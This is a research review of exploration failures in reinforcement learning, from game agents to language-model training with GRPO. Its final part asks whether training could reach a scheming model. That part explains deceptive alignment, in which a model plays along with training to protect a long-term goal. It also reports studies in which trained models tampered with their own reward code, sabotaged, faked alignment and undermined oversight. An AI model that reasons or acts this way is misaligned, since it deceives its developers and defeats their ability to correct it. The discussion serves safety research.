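The two-step task from the introduction shows how an opponent can change what pays. Right-right pays 1, and suppose that left-left pays $v$, which an improving opponent can reduce. For the forgetful agent that goes right with probability $p$ at each choice, the average return and its slope are

$$J(p) = p^2 + v\,(1-p)^2, \qquad J'(p) = 2p - 2v\,(1-p)$$

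The slope is positive when $v < p/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ and $v = 0.5$, training pushes the agent towards left-left. Once the opponent has cut $v$ below about 0.11, the same agent moves towards right-right. Its return rises from then on, because the opponent has already lowered the return from left-left and the agent doesn't have to accept a worse return to leave. An agent that had already settled at $p$ close to 0 would still move slowly, because the slope there would be tiny.

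In hide-and-seek, the seekers appear to lose little reward by experimenting with ramps once the hiders have good shelters, because chasing then earns them little.

The opponents had this effect only when the environment varied enough. With random rooms and walls, the agents reached all six stages. Without walls, they reached four when team sizes, boxes and starting positions all varied, and only two when the researchers kept all of these fixed. Training also needed enough episodes in each update. Batches half the normal size worked almost as well for the same amount of play, but training never converged with batches a quarter or an eighth of the normal size.

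A variant of the game may show a barrier becoming too hard to get past. It adds food that disappears when a hider eats it and reappears elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders need a shelter around the whole square. They learned this after 15 billion samples when the square's side was a sixth of the play area's, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they settled on a small shelter and ignored the food. The paper doesn't report whether the eight available boxes were enough for the larger shelter, so the last result may not be an exploration failure.

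### Minecraft with and without human play

To make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a player has to chop wood, craft better and better tools, smelt iron and dig deep for diamonds. This usually takes a skilled human more than 20 minutes.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave a Minecraft agent the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human, with 20 actions per second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. Even while facing a tree, a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts.

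"Video PreTraining" (Baker et al., 2022) trained a network to infer key presses and mouse movements from video, using 1,962 hours of play recorded from paid players. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and an agent learned to imitate them. The agent then trained with reinforcement learning for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or about 22 years of play. It earned a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and a penalty kept it close to the policy it had learned by imitation.

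| Starting point for reinforcement learning | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost nothing; it never reliably collected logs |
| Imitation of the internet videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting |
| Further imitation of videos about the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without the penalty | Only early items; progress stalled after 100,000 episodes |

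Human players with the same goal and time limit made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes.

The agent that started from random weights failed because it almost never sampled a reward. The agent that could not smelt iron probably failed for the same reason further along, since smelting was too rare in its behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent had the necessary skills at the start and seems to have lost them before they could earn anything. AlphaStar also gained most of its improvement from a penalty of this kind. Neither comparison shows that the agent had to pass through a low-reward region. (Pretraining gives language models a similar head start.)

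DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Its world model, a network trained on the agent's stored experience, predicts what will happen after each action. A critic and an actor, like those in DDPG, learn from these predictions. The actor practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps, so it can learn from a rare success many times without repeating it in the game.

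DreamerV3 explores through an entropy bonus that has the same weight on every task. It divides returns by their typical range to keep the bonus in proportion, but it never scales up small returns. Scaling them up would magnify noise when rewards are rare, and the noise could outweigh the bonus and stop exploration. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 reliably found diamonds in Minecraft, while the other algorithms they compared got only as far as the iron pickaxe.

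DreamerV3 got past a barrier that stopped other learners, without demonstrations or a staged series of easier tasks. The world model doesn't fully explain why it succeeded where Baker and colleagues' agent had failed from random weights, because the two teams gave their agents different controls. Every algorithm in Hafner and colleagues' comparison got far beyond collecting logs when learning from scratch, which suggests that much of the gap between the two teams' results comes from a difference in task difficulty. The fair comparison is between DreamerV3 and the other algorithms on the same version of the task, where the learning algorithm did make the difference.

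A successor, Dreamer 4, uses human guidance again. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) compares it with agents that learned by imitating recorded human play, and a sequence of prompts guides the agent through intermediate tasks towards diamonds. The results therefore provide little evidence about what an agent can find from reward alone.

### Scale without other help

Scale alone failed in the two most direct tests. After 10 billion steps of self-play without human data, AlphaStar was still weaker than the beginner-level opponent. The randomly initialised Minecraft agent learned almost nothing from 14 billion frames. If that agent's early behaviour was close to random, a hundred times more play would not have helped.

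More compute also did not help an agent that had stopped improving. After finishing OpenAI Five, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch using only the final version of the code and the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI Five had plateaued at a lower level, even though the same algorithm with the same settings could reach a better policy.

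The best evidence that scale alone can get past a barrier is still plain PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, but that agent had no low-reward region to cross before the first key. DreamerV3 also had no outside guidance, but it needed a better algorithm as well as a lot of play.

The other runs support the weak version of the claim, since their agents got past their barriers with help. That help did not always show the agents what to do. Randomizing Roshan's health was meant to get OpenAI Five past one particular obstacle, and AlphaStar learned whole strategies from human games. The hide-and-seek agents had only each other and a varied play area, which seems to be the least specific help that worked.

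### One history each

The researchers trained OpenAI Five in a single run, changing the game, the network or the settings more than twenty times and carrying over the trained weights each time. They went back to earlier versions when changes failed. Any of these changes could have moved the agents past a barrier or created one.

In Rerun, agents got steadily worse after they began using Divine Rapier, an item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. They improved again when the researchers banned it. The original agents did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect the order of the changes explains the difference, because the original agents encountered the item only after the researchers had switched them from individual rewards to a reward shared by the whole team.

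The researchers' controlled comparisons were much smaller than the main runs. Most of the OpenAI Five comparisons covered about a week of early training with an eighth of Rerun's batch size, so barriers that appear only at high levels of skill would not have shown up. Developers are also less likely to publish a ten-month run that never got past its barrier.

Self-play hides low-reward regions in another way. OpenAI Five's reward subtracts the opposing team's reward, so a team playing a copy of itself averages zero however well it plays. A period of worse play would therefore appear only in games against fixed opponents.

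AlphaStar's league kept almost 900 frozen copies of its agents. In a tournament among them, the main agents improved steadily throughout training, with no sign of a long stretch of worse play. Play could still have worsened briefly between two saved copies. Testing for this would require rerunning the training around a change of strategy, such as the first effective use of aircraft, and rating every version against the same opponents.

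## Reinforcement learning on language models

Like AlphaStar, a language model learns to imitate people before reinforcement learning begins, in its case by predicting human text. This lets reinforcement learning work on problems that a network with random weights could never solve. Training still stalls, mostly because the model never samples a right answer or stops sampling alternatives too soon.

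### Learning from marked answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the program scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Each answer is an episode, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). An answer can take thousands of actions but receives a single reward at the end.

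Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If the model has written $n$ answers to a problem, GRPO gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. The group's average reward serves as the baseline. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If one of eight answers is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and slightly lowers the probability of the tokens in the other seven.

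GRPO also limits each update with PPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

If all eight answers are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the update for that problem is zero. According to *POPE*, neither larger batches of problems nor longer training helps in this case. Many training programs discard such problems. Updates from other problems can still change the model's behaviour on an unsolved problem, because they alter the same network, but those changes are not directed at solving it.

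### The chance of a first success

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per answer | Chance of a right answer among 8 | Chance of a right answer among 32 | Average number of groups of 32 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
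| 1 in 10 | 57% | 97% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.032% | About 3,100 |

If training visits each problem ten times and samples 32 answers per visit, the chance of sampling at least one correct answer is 27% for a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.3% for a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

A model that always fails a problem never samples a rewarded answer, much as random play on a long Deep Sea grid is unlikely to reach the reward. The model has no reward to lose on that problem, so it does not have to cross a low-reward region to solve it. It could still lose reward on other problems if the weight changes that help it solve this one make it worse at them.

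### Problems the model never solves

*POPE* measured how often this happens with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Given 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, the model found at least one right answer for fewer than half of them. The paper also uses a harder set, built from problems that the model failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens.

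A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. On the hard set, the model got 0.57% of its answers right, or about 1 in 175.

Adding an entropy bonus to make the model explore more on these problems left the share of unsolved problems about the same as under ordinary training. The model's entropy also rose out of control early in training and never recovered. Raising the upper clipping limit, so that a rare correct answer can gain probability faster, worked no better.

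The researchers also rewarded the model for pass@k directly, and results got worse as $k$ increased. To keep the model using a variety of approaches, this objective gives some credit to wrong answers, which narrows the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. When right answers are rare, the model then learns less from each one.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

One experiment tested whether skills from easy problems carry over to hard ones by training a model on 256 hard problems together with 256 easy ones, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first, but it soon flattened out at a lower level than training on the hard problems alone had reached.

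A smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem helps explain why. When the model trained only on the hard problem, its reward stayed at zero until it solved the problem by chance, after which it learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated topic slowed learning on the hard problem considerably, while adding a closely related one slowed it less. The researchers attribute the slowdown to ray interference, as in the bandit with two contexts.

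Giving the model part of a human solution improved results. For each hard problem, the method searched for the shortest opening section of the solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. Training then used an equal mixture of problems with and without this opening. The model learned only from its own continuations and was never trained to reproduce the human text.

The table shows success rates in percent on the hard training problems and on two competitions, AIME and the harder HMMT.

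| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| The same, with partial solutions | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
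| The same, with partial solutions | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone, without partial solutions or other guidance, raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%. A few lucky successes were therefore enough to start learning on problems that the model had failed 128 times. However, this gain was measured on the training problems, and the model's AIME score hardly changed.

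Adding 1,000 easy problems removed nearly all of the gain on hard problems but raised the AIME score by 12 points. A developer who tracked only AIME would have missed the loss.

Giving a language model partial solutions works much like the backward algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge, which also started episodes closer to the reward. The model still has to learn to reach that point without help. The researchers think it does so because it goes back over the given steps while working on the rest, and so practises them. As this explanation predicts, when they told the model not to restate any of the partial solution, it solved more problems with partial solutions but fewer without them.

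Training the model to imitate the human solutions worked much worse. The resulting model's pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.0%, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

### Entropy collapse

A model can also stop sampling correct answers that it used to find. Researchers usually measure a language model's entropy as an average over the tokens of an answer, and this average often falls close to zero during training with verifiable rewards.

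The softmax formula shows how reinforcing a token changes entropy. If $H$ is the entropy of the choice and $\theta(a)$ is the score of token $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta(a)} = -\pi(a)\,\bigl(\ln \pi(a) + H\bigr)$$

Raising a token's score lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. For four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.39, so reinforcing the first token makes the model's output less varied and reinforcing any of the others makes it more varied.

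Most tokens in a sampled answer are ones the model already considered likely, so reinforcing a right answer mostly lowers entropy and penalising a wrong one mostly raises it. Entropy falls overall when right answers contain likelier tokens than wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B did contain likelier tokens before reinforcement learning.

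Cui and colleagues (2025) showed that tokens with both high probability and high advantage contribute most to entropy collapse. They proposed a method called Clip-Cov, which limits the updates on these tokens. Jin and colleagues, who build on this work, traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and their remedy adjusts the weight of these tokens.

When the model was trained with GRPO on the same set of about 17,000 problems without an entropy bonus, its entropy fell quickly, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose sharply before levelling off. Another run added an adaptive bonus, which switches on only when entropy drops below its level before training and grows for as long as entropy stays below it. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around the starting level, and accuracy ended up higher than without the bonus.

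Keeping a model's choices varied preserves behaviour that it already samples now and then. Entropy bonuses still fail on the hard problems because the model almost never solves them, and choosing tokens more randomly rarely produces a right answer.

Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% stopped entropy from collapsing and even increased it, because the probabilities of rare tokens that earn reward could then grow more. Making several updates from each batch of answers sped up any rise or fall in entropy that was already under way. Less varied training problems made the collapse worse, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

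Entropy alone is a poor measure of a model's performance. Jin and colleagues compared entropy with average accuracy at different points in training and found rank correlations of 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on a programming benchmark.

They say entropy collapse usually leads to premature convergence to a local optimum. However, a lack of variety could by itself explain the plateau. A model that writes nearly the same answer every time gets the same reward, so its advantages are all zero and training stops, whether or not a low-reward region lies nearby.

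### Why a plain entropy bonus fails

Robots and Atari agents have few actions, but a language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens at every step. An even choice among 10 sensible tokens has an entropy of 2.3 nats, and an even choice among 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats. An entropy bonus is therefore five times as large for near-random text as for an even choice among ten sensible tokens.

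In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus. The model remained stable with a bonus coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005 its entropy exploded at step 40. Its first-token probabilities were then almost even across the whole vocabulary, and its answers had become mostly meaningless. Long answers probably make this worse, since one strange token makes the next choice more uncertain.

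Their alternative, SIREN, computes the entropy bonus over only the most likely tokens and applies it only at the positions in an answer where the model is most uncertain, such as the words that open a new line of reasoning. SIREN also aims to keep entropy at its level from the start of training instead of maximizing it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the plain bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. When Jiang and colleagues took a majority vote over many answers, SIREN reached 54.6% and the plain bonus 49.2%. Some of these benchmarks are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so SIREN's 6.6-point lead over the next best method there amounts to two problems.

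### Two logged collapses

Research papers usually report averages over successful methods. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) records failures in detail, although most come from single runs by one practitioner with a few processors.

In one project, Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. A large entropy bonus turned the output into noise, and no smaller setting was stable. Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse. With Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated less and less and settled at roughly 0.64 to 0.73.

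In Verma's second, harder project, a model with 14 billion weights had to fix real software bugs by typing commands. It received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

Verma tried five more versions. With the entropy repaired, the last one ran stably until step 146, but the average reward stayed flat and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. By then Verma had added smaller rewards for actions such as running commands and producing changes, and the model earned them without fixing more bugs. Verma concluded that a model of this size could not solve enough of these bugs to learn from test results alone.

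Verma presents the sequence as a series of single changes, but several versions altered more than one setting. The final version changed the learning rate, the clipping, a penalty and the number of turns. The log shows that the model became stable without learning, but it isn't enough to determine which change made it stable.

In another of Verma's runs, low entropy was a false alarm. He stopped the run at around step 50 because he thought entropy had fallen too far. The model's score on held-out problems was 0.586 at that point, and after he resumed the run it rose to about 0.65 before levelling off.

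### Sharpening or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. Some argue that it only makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, training on reward alone would keep the model close to what it can already do.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result, training often raised pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt), but given many attempts, the trained model solved no more problems than the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), and sometimes fewer.

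Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's average pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, while lowering its average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%, because the model now usually fails the second problem even with 256 attempts.

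Verma found a pattern like this in a model trained on mathematics. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but with 64 attempts the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, but the trained model also solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed to solve. Verma did not test ProRL, which trains for longer on more varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model that training compares against. Its supporters claim it produces stronger gains.

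Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the sharpening idea more literally. They compared a small base model with its GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tried to get the same gain from the base model alone by power sampling, which samples answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. For example, it changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three answers to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

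On MATH-500, an easier benchmark than AIME, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. This is evidence that training does more than favour the base model's most likely answers. But power sampling had trouble with long answers, and 22.4% of them ended without a final result, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling. A better sampler might recover more of the gain from training.

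Zhang and colleagues next let the base model write the answers but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. Verma also found that, in short mathematical texts, 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in token probabilities from training, mostly where the base model had been uncertain.

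With 256 attempts, the combined model also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5% versus 61.4%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can keep most of the improvement and much of the base model's variety, so the loss of variety may be an avoidable side effect of training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving steps that the model can already do and combining them. This is plausible because improvements at each step compound. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, and has only a 0.15% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. In practical tests this would look like a new ability, although training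 only made each step more reliable.

Much of the dispute may therefore result from how ability is measured. A test with 256 attempts can't distinguish an ability that the base model lacks from one that it shows a few times in a million. The results on the hard problems described above are ambiguous for the same reason. Ordinary training raised pass@16 on them from 7.4% to 32.9%, but a base model that gets 0.57% of its answers right could solve up to about half of the problems with 128 attempts.

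In either case, the model needs some right answers to learn from, either to the problem itself or to simpler problems that share its steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that ordinary training has no way to get beyond the base model's range, and that outside structure must first make the reward informative. This is close to the weak version of the claim, but the obstacle here is a lack of right answers. None of these studies measured a low-reward region.

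### Exploration within one episode

So far, exploration has meant trying different behaviour across many episodes while training changes the weights. A model can also explore within one episode, with its weights fixed, by trying something and using the result to change its approach.

Models that check their work and backtrack are more likely to sample a reward, which makes learning across episodes easier. Suppose each approach to a problem works 1% of the time. If the model tries one approach per answer, 32 answers have a 28% chance of including a right one. If it can recognise a wrong result and try 20 independent approaches within each answer, the chance is above 99%.

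ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests exploration within an episode more directly. Its interactive environments are similar to small games but come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score among leading AI models was 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

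On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when different software connected it to the games. That software used OpenAI features designed to manage what stays in the model's context as an episode gets longer. A model that appears not to explore within an episode may therefore be partly failing to keep track of what it has already tried.

The rise in scores is weak evidence about whether training can cross a low-reward region, because the models' weights don't change while they play and it is unclear from the scores which training methods produced the improvement. The scores do show that by September 2026 a model could explore unfamiliar environments far better than any model could in March.

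## Whether the record shows that training cannot reach a scheming model

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a roughly 25% chance that standard methods would produce a schemer if used to train a highly capable, goal-directed model that understood its own training. He also gives a reason they might not, which closely resembles the claim that training can't cross a low-reward region.

### The argument from small steps

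A schemer does well in training to gain power later, so it needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode. It also needs to understand that it is in training, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes how training could give a model a goal that leads it to scheme. A model learns to collect gold coins in each episode, but its notion of a gold coin is slightly wrong, so it loses some reward. It also learns enough about the world to know what its trainers want. Training then changes its goal from collecting coins in this episode to collecting them for ever. The model now has a reason to do exactly what the trainers want, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can collect coins later. Its reward rises to about the best it can achieve. Hubinger calls the change of goal a "really short and simple modification", because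 the model can already work out how to act on the new goal.

Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could find this benefit. A gradient reflects only the effect of tiny changes to the weights, so training would need a series of tiny changes from one model to the other, each of which raised reward. If training lengthens the goal's horizon only slightly, the model may gain nothing, because it still can't expect to escape modification within that time. Removing the time limit altogether may be too big a change for the gradient to reflect. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to his synapses would make him devote himself to the far future.

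Hubinger's example also works best if a model keeps its goal separate from its skills, so that training can swap one goal for another. If goals, habits and skills are tangled together, training would have to change much more than the goal. Robert Kirk raises a related problem in a comment on Hubinger's talk. Some habits, such as wrapping up a task near the end of an episode, only make sense within a time limit, so they don't easily become long-term goals.

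Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. Intuitions about which places small steps can't reach are unreliable when there are so many dimensions to move in, and he gives "you can't evolve eyes" as an example of such an intuition. *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a separately posted part of his report, calls this point a "relatively strong objection" to stories like Hubinger's. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the small-step method that trains neural networks.) Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the path hardly matters, because training can reach almost any solution that fits the data and ends up at the simplest.

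### Which has to come first

The two-step task from the introduction can represent this dispute. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the model acts on a goal that extends beyond the episode, and let $q$ be the probability that it then works out that it should play along with training. Suppose playing along earns 1. A model with a long-term goal that doesn't play along earns 0.7, because it sometimes gives up reward now for something later. A model with an ordinary goal earns $a$. The average reward and its slope in $p$ are

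$$J = (1-p)\,a + p\,\bigl[q + 0.7\,(1-q)\bigr], \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 0.7 + 0.3\,q - a$$

| Chance of playing along, $q$ | Slope if the ordinary goal earns 0.8 | Slope if the ordinary goal earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.17 | −0.03 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the order of learning matters. If the model understands nothing about training, a long-term goal lowers its reward, and training removes the goal. If it understands training well while its ordinary goal is still faulty, a long-term goal raises its reward from the start, so the model has no low-reward region to cross. When $p$ is zero, raising $q$ does not lower reward, and pretraining or other tasks can raise $q$.

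If the ordinary goal already earns full reward, a long-term goal cannot earn more. Hubinger makes the same point about a model whose goal exactly matches the trainers' aim. But he expects a model to understand the world before its goal matches exactly, because most of the early gains in reward come from learning how the world works, and each further correction to the goal gains less. Carlsmith points out that correcting the goal may be at least as easy as making it long-term. A model that collects round gold things needs only a small change to collect gold coins.

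### What the stuck agents would have to share with a schemer

Exploration failures on Deep Sea or in Atari games are relevant to scheming only if a future schemer would face the same obstacles: a low-reward region in its way, almost no chance of sampling the behaviour beyond that region, and no help from pretraining or generalisation.

A low-reward region could lie between a model in training and scheming. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Training would penalise that. Developers could also offer a model the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and penalise it for accepting. But Carlsmith notes that this works reliably only before the model understands training, because one that does might refuse the offer to protect its goal. The penalty would then disappear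 just when a long-term goal began to increase reward. Few of the stuck agents have been shown to face a low-reward region.

The chance of sampling the behaviour is harder to judge. A random agent on a long Deep Sea grid almost never finds the treasure, and a language model gets no direct update from a problem it never solves. But a model on its way to scheming would already be getting reward on its tasks. Training reinforces a right answer whatever reasoning led to it, so the model needs only a few episodes in which it acts on a long-term goal, without any new reward.

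A very low starting $p$ could still keep training from reaching a scheming model. In the toy model with $a = 0.8$ and $q$ fixed at 0.9, a policy that starts at $p = 0.01$ takes about 640 units of training time to reach $p = 0.5$, while one that starts at 0.0001 takes about 59,000. None of the studies described so far measured $p$ in a real model. Carlsmith thinks a model trained on human text may already be close to situational awareness because it has so much of the relevant general knowledge, but that concerns $q$ more than $p$. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce schemers, since predicting text is a simple objective.

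Pretraining is the clearest difference. Most of the stuck agents started from random weights, whereas large language models and AlphaStar first learned to imitate people.

### When the long-term goal comes first

Carlsmith's objection about small steps applies to goals that training creates because scheming earns high reward. He thinks the objection is much weaker if a long-term goal arises for some other reason and the model later works out that playing along with training would serve that goal.

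Suppose a model learns to want gold coins over all time before it knows that it is in training. If its episodes offer few chances to trade coins now for coins later, it earns as much reward as it would if it wanted coins only in the current episode. The model later learns how training works and starts doing what training rewards in order to get more coins in the long run, and its reward need not fall at any point.

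There is reason to expect goals that extend beyond the training episode, because a goal doesn't come with a time limit by default. A model with the goal of solving a maths problem may still have that goal after its five minutes run out. Models may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which don't correspond neatly to the calendar time over which training evaluates their actions. On the other hand, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and it penalises any effort the model wastes on it. Carlsmith thinks one of the weaker parts of the standard story is the assumption that a suitably ambitious long-term goal will appear, but he still takes this route to scheming seriously.

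In an intermediate case, a long-term drive might arise as one among many and produce scheming in a small share of the model's reasoning. Training could then strengthen the scheming step by step, because each increase would raise reward. In the toy model, this is a policy with a small positive $p$ and a high $q$.

### Equal reward, different motives

The experiments on stuck agents compare the agents' behavior and the reward it earns, but a schemer and an honest model can behave in exactly the same way during training.

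Hubinger illustrates the problem with an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. It can learn to sort them by colour or by shape, and both rules classify every training image correctly. Only a test with the colours swapped reveals which rule it learned. In another experiment he describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and it learned to go right.

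Reward alone can't separate motives that lead to the same answers. If a language model writes eight right answers to a problem, four from honest motives and four from scheming ones, GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, so training on that problem neither favours nor removes the scheming answers. The mix of motives can still change by chance, or because of what the model learns on other problems.

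A scheming model earns no more reward than an honest model that does the task equally well. So when agents stuck in local optima fail to find higher reward, that is little evidence about which of the two models training would produce.

Schemers and non-schemers may get slightly different rewards. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether the time has come to defect, and developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. He also compares two factory farm workers, one who loves the work and one who hates it but wants the wages to donate to animal charities. The second will probably do the job worse because compassion gets in the way. If a model's values affect its skills in the same way, training would push mildly against schemers throughout, rather than create a barrier on the way to scheming.

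A barrier that keeps training from reaching a scheming model could also keep it from removing one. Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming often assume that a schemer arises early and then locks itself in. Hubinger cites the variation between reinforcement learning runs as evidence that the path of training matters. If training does tend to stay where it first settles, as the robot policies of Rahn and colleagues did within each run, a schemer that arose early could persist. A model that understood its training might also limit its own exploration, which would make it even harder to remove.

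### Experiments on gradual routes

Published experiments address this question more directly than any Atari game does, but none of those described here turned an ordinary model into a schemer through reward alone.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded tampering with a record of the model's work. On a final task that it had not trained on, a model that had gone through the series altered the code that calculated its own reward in rare cases. It did not have to discover this behaviour by trial and error, because the habit carried over from easier cheating. The result shows that a gradual route with a reward at every step can lead to this behaviour, but the researchers built the steps themselves, so it does not show that ordinary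 training contains such a route.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic made sure that a model knew ways to cheat on tests, then rewarded it for using them on coding tasks from the company's real training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations in ways that training had not rewarded, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. Similar actions and rewards therefore led to different models, depending on what the cheating meant in context.

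In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread with simpler rewards. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini on requests about health, law, car maintenance or programming, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate or insecure answers. They tested it on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, which became more common as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Some models described themselves in their reasoning as a "bad boy" or a similar character.

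The reward was a single number per answer and never specified this broader character. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. If so, the model would not need to build the new disposition one rewarded piece at a time. A robot learning to stack bricks has no such stored behaviour.

Other results from the same paper limit the comparison. Models that learned to exploit flawed tests in real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. The researchers also reversed the broad misalignment of a model trained on insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples, which seems to count against a wide barrier between the two dispositions. But this retraining was supervised, which avoids the plateaus that slow learning from reward, so the result doesn't show that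 reward alone could reverse the misalignment.

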